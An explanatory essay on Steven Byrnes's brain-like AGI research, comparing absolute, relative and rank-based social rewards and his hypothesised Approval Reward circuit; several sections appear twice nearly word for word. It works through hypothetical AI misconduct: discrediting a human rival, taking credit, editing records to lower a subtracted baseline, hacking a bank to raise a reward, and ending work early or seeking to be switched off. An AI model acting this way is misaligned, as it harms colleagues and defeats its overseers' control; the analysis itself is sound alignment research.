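# Absolute and relative social reward in brain-like AGI

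## Brain-like AGI and the ways to score approval

A social reward is a number that a learning system receives for how people respond to it. A designer can make this reward absolute, so that it depends only on the approval the AI receives, or relative, so that it falls when others receive more approval or depends on the AI's rank among them. Suppose that an AI that learns from praise finishes a project with a human colleague, and their manager praises both, the human more warmly. With a relative reward, the AI receives less than if the manager had said nothing to the human, while with an absolute reward it receives the same amount in both cases.

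The question matters because of a proposal about brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. A brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would do this by learning and planning with algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has spent years studying how to build one that cares about people. One ingredient he considers is "Approval Reward", which the agent receives when someone who matters to it seems to feel good while thinking about the agent.

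### Rewards, drives and desires

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to make whatever preceded a high score more likely. Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that such agents reached superhuman level at Atari games and Go in the 2010s. He expects AI research to return to them after its turn to language models, though he admits that few researchers agree. The agents he has in mind also build a model of the world and use it to judge a plan before trying it.

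The reward function is the part of the program that produces the number. Byrnes describes it in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill with whatever they want, and he thinks no other choice does more to determine whether a brain-like AGI ends up with acceptable motives. The same learning algorithm will get good at chess with one reward function and at Go with another, but it may also get good at things nobody intended. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post in Byrnes's online series, sets out his picture of the brain and gives an example. A programmer who wants an AI to make money will probably reward it for the balance of a bank account, and that will work until the AI is competent enough to borrow the money or hack the bank's website.

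He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output is more or less random at first and becomes useful through experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. It holds specific rules set by the genome, such as how to vomit and when to get goosebumps, and it sends rewards to the learning part. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their brainstems reward it. An innate drive is one term in the steering part's built-in reward function, such as "pain is bad" or "eating when hungry is good". There are dozens of these drives.

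The anatomy is open to dispute, and an essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher who favours the theory, says its details are far from validated. In support of the theory, the essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this variety if those regions held evolution's detailed instructions, but a catalogue of cell types is indirect evidence about what the cells do. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Even if he is wrong about which parts of the brain do which job, an AI designer can use the same division of labour, since a program can have one component that scores and another that learns.

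Desires are distinct from rewards, and grow out of drives and experience together. No gene could directly specify a desire to get out of debt, for example, because the steering part has no concept of debt. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, whose friends think wine is great. When Bob talks about wine, his friends warm to him, and this feels good. His drive for their good opinion thus produces a desire about wine, and he eventually becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

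A reward also doesn't determine which desire an AI will learn from it. An AI rewarded for the approval of someone who approves of honesty might come to value honesty, or it might come to value seeming honest. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn, because how the AI comes across predicts the person's immediate reaction. Similarly, an AI could learn to want its colleague out of the way even if its reward function contains no comparison.

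### Why start from human instincts

Programmers can write any reward function they know how to compute, so they need a reason to borrow from the human one. Byrnes's reason is that people sometimes turn out kind. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he says human social instincts seem to prove that at least one reward function does not produce a ruthless seeker of power.

Byrnes also argues that learning alone cannot make an AI kind. If MuZero, a reinforcement learning program, received zero reward whatever happened, it would emit random outputs forever and never start pursuing justice. His human example is high-functioning sociopaths. The ones he has known could say what was honourable but were not moved by it. This is anecdotal, but it illustrates a real possibility, that an agent can understand ethics and not care. Raising the AI in a loving family would not be enough either. People have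 tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, he notes in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, and the stories often end with somebody losing a limb. He proposes combining suitable innate instincts with suitable life experience.

This is not a case for copying human instincts wholesale. An AGI will not grow up in a human body and culture at human speed, so the same drives may produce different behaviour in it. Because observing people is therefore not enough to predict what an AGI will do, Byrnes says somebody has to work out how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and there is no textbook on this.

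Some human instincts would also be bad to give a powerful machine. Byrnes would leave out schadenfreude, rage and the lust for power, and in the 2026 *Notes* he adds status-seeking to that list. He had already said in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that he did not necessarily want AGIs to seek status.

He would like to borrow Approval Reward and leave out status-seeking, but *Social drives 2* (2025), his main account of Approval Reward, describes it as a source of status-seeking. If it feels good when people think well of you, you will want people to think well of you in general, and from the outside that looks like seeking status. He thinks designers could turn down the circuit behind schadenfreude and turn up the one behind compassion, with some side effects, but he warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. Whether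 this is true of approval and status depends partly on whether "status" means having people's admiration or having more of it than someone else does.

### Scoring the same praise three ways

To illustrate the difference, suppose the manager's praise gives the AI 6 units of approval and the human 9. Let *r* be the AI's reward, *a* the approval the AI receives and *b* the approval the human receives.

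A relative reward has a comparison weight, λ, which sets how much of the human's approval the designer subtracts. The table uses λ = 1/2 and also includes a cruder relative reward that depends only on rank.

People easily confuse relative reward with a third possibility, expectation-relative reward. This measures the AI's approval against *e*, the amount the AI expected or used to receive. In the table, *e* is 4, the amount the AI had grown used to.

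| Kind of social reward | Formula | AI's reward if the human receives 9 | AI's reward if the human receives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | *r* = *a* | 6 | 6 |
| Relative, by amount | *r* = *a* − λ*b*, with λ = ½ | 1.5 | 6 |
| Relative, by rank | *r* = 1 if *a* > *b*, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expectation-relative | *r* = *a* − *e*, with *e* = 4 | 2 | 2 |

Only the relative rewards change when the human's praise disappears. An AI that expected 8 would score −2 on the expectation-relative formula, and one might call it disappointed, but it would have no grievance against its colleague. In people, disappointment and grievance tend to occur together. The brain does seem to use an expectation-relative quantity, since the responses of some dopamine neurons closely track the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. But that difference is a learning signal,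 and the brain could compute it from an absolute reward.

Rewards are zero-sum if they always add up to the same total, so that one party's gain is another's loss, and positive-sum if they can rise together. Suppose we score the human by the same formulas as the AI. Their absolute rewards total 15, and the total rises if the manager praises both more. If each party's reward subtracts all of the other's approval (λ = 1), the AI gets −3 and the human 3, and the total stays at zero however much the manager praises them. Rank is also zero-sum, ties aside, because only one of them can come first. If each reward subtracts only half of the other's approval (λ = ½), the total is 7.5, and more praise for both would raise it. So a relative reward can be positive-sum and still give the AI a reason to resent its colleague's success.

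The other pair is prestige and dominance. People defer to prestige out of admiration and to dominance out of fear. An AI has prestige if the human lets it choose the next project because she rates its judgement, and dominance if she does so because it has read her email and might use it against her. Byrnes connects only prestige with Approval Reward. He attributes dominance to a separate innate drive, which he loosely describes in *Social status part 2/2* as a drive to feel feared. If he is right that the drives are separate, designers who leave out the drive to feel feared still have to decide whether to leave out comparison, because an agent that cares only for admiration may still want more of it than anyone else has.

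### Indifference is not goodwill

An AI with the absolute reward is better described as indifferent to whether the human is praised than as friendly. If the AI had a button that erased the manager's praise of the human, pressing it would raise the AI's reward by 4.5 units under the relative formula in the table. Under the absolute formula, pressing it would not change the AI's reward, so the reward would give the AI no reason either to press the button or to leave it alone.

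Suppose the AI passes off the human's best idea as its own, and its approval rises from 6 to 7 while hers falls from 9 to 2. The absolute formula counts this as an improvement of one unit and leaves out her loss of seven. The AI isn't acting out of malice, since it would take the credit just as readily if she benefited. It might hold back because people who found out would think less of it, but then its restraint depends on how likely they are to find out. Human approval-seeking has the same weakness, and Byrnes lists jockeying for credit among the ways it goes wrong.

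The AI's reward function needs something more for the AI to wish its colleague well. Byrnes's candidate is Sympathy Reward, which the agent receives when someone it regards as a friend seems to feel good, whether or not they are thinking about the agent. If the human is delighted by her score of 9, an AI with Sympathy Reward gets some reward for her delight on top of its own 6. A negative comparison weight would have a similar effect, because it adds her approval to the AI's reward instead of subtracting it. Byrnes considers giving an AGI both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. If that AGI were generous towards its colleagues, the absence of comparison in its Approval Reward would not be enough to explain why.

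Comparison with others could enter such an AI in three ways. First, a programmer could write it into the reward function. In Byrnes's deliberately oversimplified sketch of human envy, for example, an agent that is not happy receives negative reward when it notices that someone else is. Second, comparison could arise through the learning algorithm. An AI with a purely absolute reward might learn what praise to expect by watching what its colleagues get, or discover that outdoing them is a good way to win approval. Third, comparison could come from the social world. A manager may have one promotion to give and limited attention, so that more for the human means less for the AI, whichever reward function the programmers chose.

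Byrnes therefore adds an innate friend–enemy parameter. When it is positive, another person's pleasure feels good to you and their displeasure feels bad, and when it is negative, the reverse is true.

He also needs to explain why some people's feelings matter more to you than others'. His neighbour and his boss are both friends in this sense, but he reacts more strongly to his boss. He thinks the difference is physiological arousal, a momentary jump in alertness that depends on how much seems to be at stake. Arousal scales the reward up or down.

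A simplified formula for the whole circuit would be:

*r* = *f* × *s* × *v*

Here *f* is the friend–enemy parameter, *s* is arousal (the stakes), and *v* is how good the other person seems to feel, with negative values for displeasure. If the person is a friend and is thinking about you, *r* is Approval Reward.

This equation is only an interpretation, since Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams and gives no such equation. He thinks arousal is more than a multiplier, because high arousal is unpleasant by itself, as when people feel overwhelmed. He also expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness. Crossing zero between the two might then change the kind of behaviour as well as its direction.

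Suppose an AI has this circuit and works for the manager who praised both it and its human colleague. The AI regards the manager as a friend, and much depends on him. The numbers below are invented, and chosen so that his praise is again worth 6 units.

| Who reacts to the AI | *f* | *s* | *v* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, pleased | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| The manager, annoyed | 0.5 | 3 | −4 | −6 |
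| A friendly visitor, pleased | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A powerful enemy, pleased | −0.5 | 3 | 4 | −6 |
| A powerful enemy, annoyed | −0.5 | 3 | −4 | 6 |

If the approval that the manager gives the human rises from 0 to 9, the AI still gets 6 for its own praise. None of the three inputs represents the human's approval, so the comparison weight is zero. If the AI is watching, the circuit may even fire again, because the manager and the human both seem pleased and the AI regards both as friends. Under this formula, the immediate effect of a friend's success is a little extra reward for the AI.

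### One circuit, four rewards

The formula has no term for whether the other person is thinking about you. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need one, because the circuit fires most when somebody talks to you, stares at you or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments they are probably thinking about you. Over the years, you therefore collect many of these rewards when people feel good while thinking about you, and you learn to want that.

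An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests why the brain would be so sensitive to being looked at.

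## How Approval Reward is computed, and whether it compares

A programmer who wants to reward an AI for approval needs a way for the program to detect it. Byrnes looks for one in the human brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 essay last revised in May 2026, he proposes a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that would make being liked rewarding. The circuit is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. If he is right, the human desire for approval develops from a reward that involves no comparison with anyone else.

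### From a face to a feeling

In Byrnes's picture, the cortex learns everything a person knows and stores it without labels, in entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One entry might represent the fact that Jun just told you Xiu thinks you are cute. You might react very differently if Jun had said this about Fang, although the two facts consist of much the same kind of data. The steering part of the brain, which issues rewards, somehow has to respond to the right entry, and genes cannot specify in advance which one that is. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

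His solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem, which he thinks respond innately to human faces, voices, gait and touch. He is confident of this because nearly all animals treat their own species differently from everything else, for example when they mate, fight or care for their young. When one of these detectors fires, it triggers what he calls the social attention reflex, a brief and involuntary shift of attention. Through learning, the mere thought of an absent person can also trigger the reflex, just as someone who fears spiders gets nervous on hearing that there is one behind them.

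The brain also has to work out what that person is feeling, and it can use your own feelings to do so. The steering part already has signals for your own pleasure and pain. A small learning circuit matches these signals to the concepts active in your cortex and gradually learns which concepts go with pleasure. It learns only while you are attending to your own body, because learning at other times could produce wrong associations. For example, when you are absorbed in a novel whose hero is in a rage, the concept of rage is active in your cortex, but you may feel only mild anger or none.

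Suppose Zoe walks in smiling. For a fraction of a second, the social attention reflex disconnects your concepts of feeling from your own body, and they settle on whatever fits your other thoughts, which are now about Zoe. You have learned that smiles go with pleasure, so the concept of pleasure becomes active, and the small learning circuit responds as it would to your own pleasure. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes this response to the steering part, which treats it as Zoe's pleasure. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, but warns that even this may be an overstatement. You don't need to take Zoe's perspective, as long as something about her brings a feeling to mind.

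One reader doubted that "she's happy" and "I'm happy" are similar enough thoughts for this to work, and suggested that people respond innately to facial expressions instead. Byrnes replied that imagining yourself juggling and imagining someone else juggling are also different thoughts, but both involve the concept of juggling. He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is a good argument against an explanation based only on faces, but people could still respond innately to tone of voice.

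Whatever the channel, the steering part can use only feelings in this way. It has signals for things like pleasure, body temperature and goosebumps. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, you can work out what she sees, but your steering part has no signal for saxophones. By the same reasoning, it has no signal for Zoe preferring you to Ahmed.

### From a feeling to a reward

Zoe's pleasure could be good or bad for you, depending on whose side she is on, so Byrnes adds an innate friend–enemy parameter. When it is positive, another person's pleasure feels good to you and their displeasure feels bad, and when it is negative, the reverse is true.

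He also needs to explain why some people's feelings matter more to you than others'. His neighbour and his boss are both friends in this sense, but he reacts more strongly to his boss. He thinks this is because the reward is scaled up or down by physiological arousal, a momentary jump in alertness that tracks how much seems to be at stake.

A simplified formula for the whole circuit would be:

*r* = *f* × *s* × *v*

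Here *f* is the friend–enemy parameter, *s* is arousal (the stakes), and *v* is how good the other person seems to feel, with negative values for displeasure. *r* is Approval Reward if the person is a friend and thinking about you.

This equation is only an interpretation, since Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams and doesn't give one. He thinks arousal is more than a multiplier, because enough of it is unpleasant by itself, as when people feel overwhelmed. He also expects "friend" and "enemy" to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the ones for hunger and fullness. Crossing zero between friend and enemy might then change the kind of behaviour as well as its direction.

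Suppose an AI has this circuit and works for the manager who praised both it and its human colleague. The AI regards the manager as a friend, and a lot depends on him. The numbers below are arbitrary, but his praise is again worth 6 units.

| Who reacts to the AI | *f* | *s* | *v* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, pleased | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| The manager, annoyed | 0.5 | 3 | −4 | −6 |
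| A friendly visitor, pleased | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A powerful enemy, pleased | −0.5 | 3 | 4 | −6 |
| A powerful enemy, annoyed | −0.5 | 3 | −4 | 6 |

If the manager's approval of the human rises from 0 to 9, the AI still gets 6 for its own praise, because none of the three inputs represents the human's approval from the manager. The comparison weight is therefore zero. If the AI is watching, the human's success may also immediately give it a little extra reward, because the circuit may fire again when the manager and the human, both of whom the AI regards as friends, seem pleased.

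### One circuit, four rewards

The formula has no term for whether the other person is thinking about you. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need one, because the circuit fires most when somebody talks to you, stares at you or walks up and says "hey", and at those moments they are probably thinking about you. Over the years, you therefore get many of these rewards when people feel good while thinking about you, and you learn to want that.

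An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests why the brain would be so sensitive to another's gaze. A mouse that notices a fox turning towards it should stop hiding and run, so detecting another animal's attention would have been useful long before anyone cared about praise.

Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether you regard the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

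| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is not thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to like you and give you credit | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

The four names refer to clusters of situations, not separate drives. Byrnes now suspects the friend and enemy rows depend on different groups of cells, but he still thinks the two rewards in each row come from the same circuit.

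Byrnes himself raises a difficulty with this. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire to be liked, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other, yet in his experience the two vary somewhat independently. He answers that people differ in what sets the circuit off. He imagines Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a voice in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact. Most of her rewards come from people who are attending to her, so she ends up with a strong desire for admiration relative to her compassion. Someone who finds eye contact overwhelming, and avoids it, would end up with more compassion relative to their desire for admiration, and Byrnes thinks this happens to many autistic people. The answer is coherent, but it allows the theory to fit a wide range of personalities after the fact. He does predict that people with generally low arousal will care more about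 status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

### How sure Byrnes is

Byrnes says that his confidence falls as the essay goes on. He considers the innate detectors and their extension through learning "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the way the brain reads out other people's feelings, though he was still correcting errors in that part in his May 2026 revision. The specific circuits he proposes for compassion, approval and fear are more speculative, and he calls them oversimplified at best. He guesses that the friend–enemy neurons are somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), describes the ideas it combines as supported by neuroscience research and the combination as a sketch.

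Some animal evidence is compatible with the circuit. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free a trapped rat only if they feel friendly towards it. He admits that neither finding requires his circuit. For example, rats might squeak in a certain way when happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding. He could not immediately find evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

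A more direct test would start from the brain's face detector and examine each group of cells it connects to. Byrnes also hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks could take years rather than decades. He expects much less from psychological experiments. In the comments on *Social drives 1*, a reader proposed recording people's facial muscles while prompting them to admire and condemn the same person in quick succession. If "friend" and "enemy" exclude each other, the two expressions should alternate. Byrnes answered that several things could obscure the result, and that he could easily explain either outcome of such an experiment. If so, the everyday behaviour he often appeals to cannot give the theory much support either.

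### Imagined audiences and pride

People can receive these rewards merely by thinking. In Byrnes's example, an important person said something confusing to you an hour ago, and you feel good now because you suddenly realise it was a compliment. He explains this by proposing that some of the brain's learning helps determine the reward, in addition to the learning that follows from it. The brain learns what goes with spiders, so believing that one is nearby is unpleasant even when you can't see it. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, you would feel better as soon as you closed your eyes, and you would learn to close them.

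Approval works the same way. Imagining that your friends admire you gives a weaker version of the reward you would get from their actual admiration, and you can do it at any time. Byrnes guesses that some people think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He calls the resulting feeling pride. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel some pride when you wear them, and some more when you mock a stranger in skinny jeans, because your friends would approve of that too.

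People can rely on imagined approval only to a limited extent, because it is weaker than real approval and because they cannot believe whatever they like. Byrnes notes that if he knows Sally is unhappy, he basically cannot think that she is happy, at least not directly, although people do sometimes talk themselves into such beliefs. The same limit presumably applies to believing that Sally admires you.

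Pride also affects which of your desires you see as your own. Thinking about yourself partly involves picturing yourself as others would, so it feels good when you are doing something that people you look up to would admire. Suppose you enjoy both reading in bed and walking alone. If your friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, you will probably come to see walking as what you really want and reading as a bad habit. It would be the other way round if your friends were bookish.

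The audience doesn't have to be real. People can care how a cartoon character would judge them, even though they can't gain social standing with it. People can even lose standing by acting on pride, as when they defend a principle although they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Nobody else has to lose for them to feel this kind of pride. But if the people you look up to admire winners, you will be proud of winning, which requires somebody else to lose. In that case you learned the comparison from your audience, and it isn't part of the reward itself.

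### Why status would be a by-product

Byrnes's argument against an innate desire for status follows from the problem of unlabelled concepts. The brain can learn to recognise another person's pleasure because it has its own pleasure to learn from. Status, he argues, is too abstract for genes to specify, and social rank has no obvious bodily signal that the brain could use to train a detector. Genes could instead specify a reward that depends on other people's feelings. That reward would lead people to seek prestige, but also to want credit for helping, to want others to like them, and to want to do what their friends consider proper.

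The argument depends on Byrnes's disputed claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Even if that claim is true, the argument rules out only a reward for status as people understand it, and a cruder one might have evolved. Byrnes suspects that people react innately to tall people, which he likens to the way animals size each other up. Those animals are presumably comparing a rival's body with their own, so simple cues may support some comparisons, even if they cannot support a ranking of everyone in the office.

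Byrnes used to believe in an innate status drive. He pointed out that people start seeking status early in life and care about it even when nothing else depends on it. But the drive he had in mind was already absolute, since it rewarded people for believing that others thought well of them, and he conceded that it didn't seem enough to explain status competition. A reader agreed, objecting that a humble, helpful student may be well liked by a whole class without having high status. The objection also applies to the newer circuit, which has no term for competition, so if people compete for status and not only for affection, something outside the circuit has to explain it.

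On a rival view, prestige is always the goal and everything else is a means to it. This is a strong version of the argument in Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that much of human behaviour serves hidden, self-interested motives, and that people deceive themselves about these motives because the deception is useful. The strong version would explain why people who deny that they want to impress anyone so often behave as if they did. One reader suggested to Byrnes that a person who loves truth and argument could look into countless questions, and probably picks among them by a subconscious calculation of status. Byrnes answered that he enjoys figuring things out, cares about the future and takes pride in his principles. These motives are real alternatives to status, but they don't show that status has no influence on which questions he picks.

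He rejects the idea of evolved self-deception. He argues that genes could not make people ignorant of one particular fact about themselves, just as a programmer could not edit an image classifier's training code to confuse it about the tyres of a Toyota Camry. If he is right, people's own reports that they are not seeking status are harder to dismiss.

Suppose you bring Zoe good news. According to the prestige theory, you look forward to her thinking better of you afterwards, whereas Byrnes thinks you look forward to her being happy when you tell her. He calls this a minor dispute because both theories predict more or less the same behaviour, although the person who accepts scorn for a principle seems to be an exception. The difference is larger if prestige means rank, because Zoe can be happy with your news even if others have brought her some, but your rank in her eyes depends on what they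 brought. An agent that wanted rank would therefore have a reason to stop a colleague from bringing her better news.

Byrnes attributes dominance to a different circuit, which produces a "drive to feel feared". It has the same structure but responds to the other person's fear or submission instead of their pleasure. His model is submission in rodents, such as a rat rolling onto its back. Evolution could have favoured the drive because a dominant animal gets food and mates without having to fight for them. As drawn, the circuit would also reward you for watching a friend submit to a bully who was threatening you both, so he suggests switching it off when you are afraid yourself. This circuit contains no third party either, but two people cannot easily dominate each other, so a reward can set agents against each other without containing any comparison.

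### Whether rank returns through the back door

The weighting by arousal seems to let rank affect Approval Reward indirectly. Byrnes used to think that you crave people's admiration in proportion to how much you admire them. He now thinks it depends on how high-stakes your dealings with them feel. His nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. The stakes are higher when someone has more power over your life, as people of high rank tend to. An AI with this circuit would therefore value their approval more, even though its reward function didn't include rank.

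The reward also depends on the AI's position relative to the person who gives the approval, though not relative to others who receive it. A manager is high-stakes for the people who report to him but less so for the chief executive. If the company promotes the AI above the manager, and its arousal towards him falls from 3 to 1, his praise is worth 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 units instead of 6. The AI gets less for the same praise after rising, which is the opposite of how a reward for rank would work. It might still want to rise, in order to reach people whose praise is worth more.

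None of this means the AI loses reward when the human succeeds. That would happen only if the extra praise she receives changed one of the three inputs. The manager's enthusiasm for her might make his praise of the AI seem lukewarm, which would lower *v*. Arousal towards a reliable admirer can fade, but this could happen without any rival. A change in the friend–enemy parameter is the most worrying, because it could make the AI find the human's happiness unpleasant.

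A reader of *Social drives 1* raised this possibility, citing research by Tesser and colleagues (1988) on being outperformed at something that matters to you. The closer you are to the person who does better, the more it threatens how you see yourself. The reader asked whether the friend–enemy parameter really tracks other people's effect on your status, so that a friend who wins an award can briefly become a threat.

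Byrnes thinks craving explains envy. If Sally has a juice box and you have none, seeing her drink reminds you of juice and frustrates you. During a juice shortage, a lunch bag that normally contains juice would frustrate you in the same way, so the frustration need not be social. But Sally is a person, and you tend to see someone who causes you unpleasant feelings as less of a friend and more of an enemy. Byrnes used to consider envy a social instinct but no longer does. He described much of his reply to the reader as early, low-confidence brainstorming.

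If he is right, an AI that craved the human's 9 units of praise could come to see her as an enemy. Suppose *f* falls from 0.5 to −0.5 while she is beaming with pleasure (*v* = 4, *s* = 1). Her happiness used to add 2 units to the AI's reward and now subtracts 2. The effect might not last, because Byrnes thinks *f* depends on which aspect of a person you have in mind. He suggests that Genghis Khan can switch from enemy to friend within a sentence, as you turn from the people he killed to his talent as a leader.

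This kind of rivalry requires a frustration reaction outside the approval circuit and a friend–enemy parameter that can become negative. In an AGI, programmers could fix the parameter at a positive value.

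## What changes when others' approval is subtracted

Programmers could leave envy out of an AGI and still add a comparison on purpose. If they wanted the AI to keep improving, for example, they might score it against the best human in its field. The simplest way to do this is with the relative reward described earlier:

*r* = *a* − λ*b*

As before, *a* is the AI's approval, *b* is the human's and λ is the comparison weight. A negative λ adds the human's approval instead of subtracting it.

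### What the AI will pay to hurt a rival

Suppose people's approval of an AI is 6 and their approval of a human expert is 8. The AI can improve its own work (A), discredit the human (B) or teach the human (C). Discrediting the human lowers people's approval of the AI somewhat, because they dislike the attack. Teaching the human leaves the AI less time for its own work.

| Action | AI's approval | Human's approval | Reward at λ = −1 | At λ = 0 | At λ = ½ | At λ = 1 |
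|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: improve own work | 8 | 8 | 16 | **8** | **4** | 0 |
| B: discredit the human | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 | **1** |
| C: teach the human | 7 | 10 | **17** | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 6 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

The rewards for A, B and C are 8 − 8λ, 5 − 4λ and 7 − 10λ, respectively. With λ = 0, A has the highest reward, so the AI improves its own work. B's reward is higher than A's when 4λ exceeds 3, so the AI discredits the human if λ is above 0.75. C's reward is higher than A's when λ is below −0.5.

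λ is the amount of its own approval that the AI will give up to reduce the human's approval by one unit. If the AI chooses B over A, it loses 3 units and the human loses 4, so it must be willing to give up at least three quarters of a unit for each unit the human loses. If it chooses C over A, it loses 1 unit and the human gains 2, so it must value each unit of the human's approval at half a unit of its own or more.

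The threshold of 0.75 depends on the alternatives, so a λ below it is not always safe. At λ = ½, the AI makes the same choice as an AI with no comparison in its reward. But if it is already working as well as it can, A is no longer available, and discrediting the human (B) gives it a reward of 3, while teaching or doing nothing gives it 2. Without A, the AI chooses B at any λ above ⅓. A moderately rivalrous AI could therefore behave well until it has no room left to improve.

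### Totals and ranks

Now replace the human with a second AI that has the same kind of reward. The two rewards add up to

(*a* − λ*b*) + (*b* − λ*a*) = (1 − λ)(*a* + *b*)

This is why the total in the manager example was stuck at zero with λ = 1 but could rise with λ = ½.

In a larger group, the result depends on how the programmers extend the formula. If each agent subtracts λ times the average approval of the others, the total reward is still (1 − λ) times the group's total approval. If each agent subtracts λ times the approval of every other agent, the multiplier becomes 1 − λ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of agents. With λ = ½, that is ½ for two agents but −1.5 for six, so in the group of six the total reward falls when everyone receives more approval.

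Agents rewarded by rank can't raise their combined reward, because the total depends only on how many agents there are. Suppose each agent gets one point for every agent it outranks and half a point for every agent it ties with. Each pair then contributes one point, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which is 1 point for two agents and 45 for ten.

Rank also ignores the size of a lead. If the AI in the example gets 1 for coming first and 0 otherwise, it will discredit the human, because B is the only action that puts it ahead. It prefers a world in which it receives approval of 5 and the human receives 4 to one in which both receive 8. An AI that is far behind gains nothing from a small act of sabotage, so a rank reward creates the strongest motive to sabotage close rivals.

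### When subtraction changes nothing

Some comparisons give the agent no reason to harm anyone. Write *c*(*x*) for whatever the programmers subtract when the agent takes action *x*. The agent chooses between two actions, *x* and *y*, by the difference between their rewards:

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) = [*a*(*x*) − *a*(*y*)] − [*c*(*x*) − *c*(*y*)]

If the agent's actions don't affect *c*, the last bracket is zero and the agent ranks its actions as if the programmers had subtracted nothing. If the agent can change *c*, lowering it by one unit is worth as much as gaining one unit of approval, so the agent has a motive to lower it.

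For example, the programmers could subtract 8 because that is what the expert earned last year. The rewards for A, B and C would then be 0, −3 and −1, which rank them in the same order as with no comparison. The expert's current approval also starts at 8, but if the programmers subtract that instead, the rewards become 0, 1 and −3, and the AI discredits the expert.

Subtracting other people's approval therefore gives the agent a motive to harm them only if it can change the number being subtracted. A baseline that is harmless at first could become a target as the system becomes more capable. An AI that can only do its job can't change last year's approval, but a more capable one might edit the records or persuade people to revise their opinion of the expert.

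One innocent reason to subtract a baseline is that it can help an agent learn from less experience. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) reports this benefit from subtracting a running estimate based on the agent's own rewards.

### When the agent can end the comparison

The baseline result does not hold if the AI can end the project early, because it can then change how many times the programmers subtract the baseline. Suppose the AI receives 6 units of approval a day and the programmers subtract a fixed 8, leaving it with −2 a day. Its total is −20 if the project lasts ten days, but −2 if it ends the project after one.

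De Asis and colleagues point out that subtracting a large enough constant from the reward makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, and adding one makes it best to carry on. Neither effect occurs in a task that never ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) discusses these effects as termination bias and survival bias. An AI whose score was always negative because people compared it with a brilliant human might finish its work carelessly or try to get itself switched off. With an absolute approval reward, an AI that received some praise every day could gain by dragging out the project.

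A repair comes from older work on reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. These rewards can go wrong. In one early experiment, an agent that received extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The programmer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from *s* to a new situation *s′*, it receives

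*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor, γ, sets how much less the agent values a reward that comes one step later. The agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses it when it moves back down, so riding in circles brings no net reward. If the final situation has a potential of zero, all the potentials over an episode cancel except the one at the start, and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting situation. The agent cannot influence that number, so this is the baseline result applied to a whole episode.

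De Asis and colleagues use this to make a constant baseline safe when episodes can end. At the agent's last step, their method subtracts *b*/(1 − γ) instead of *b*, where *b* is now the constant. This is as much as it would have subtracted if the agent had carried on forever. With *b* = 8 and γ = 0.9, it subtracts 80 at the last step. The AI that receives 6 a day gets 6 − 80 = −74 if it quits today and 60 − 80 = −20 if it never quits. Carrying on is better by 54, the same as if the programmers had subtracted nothing.

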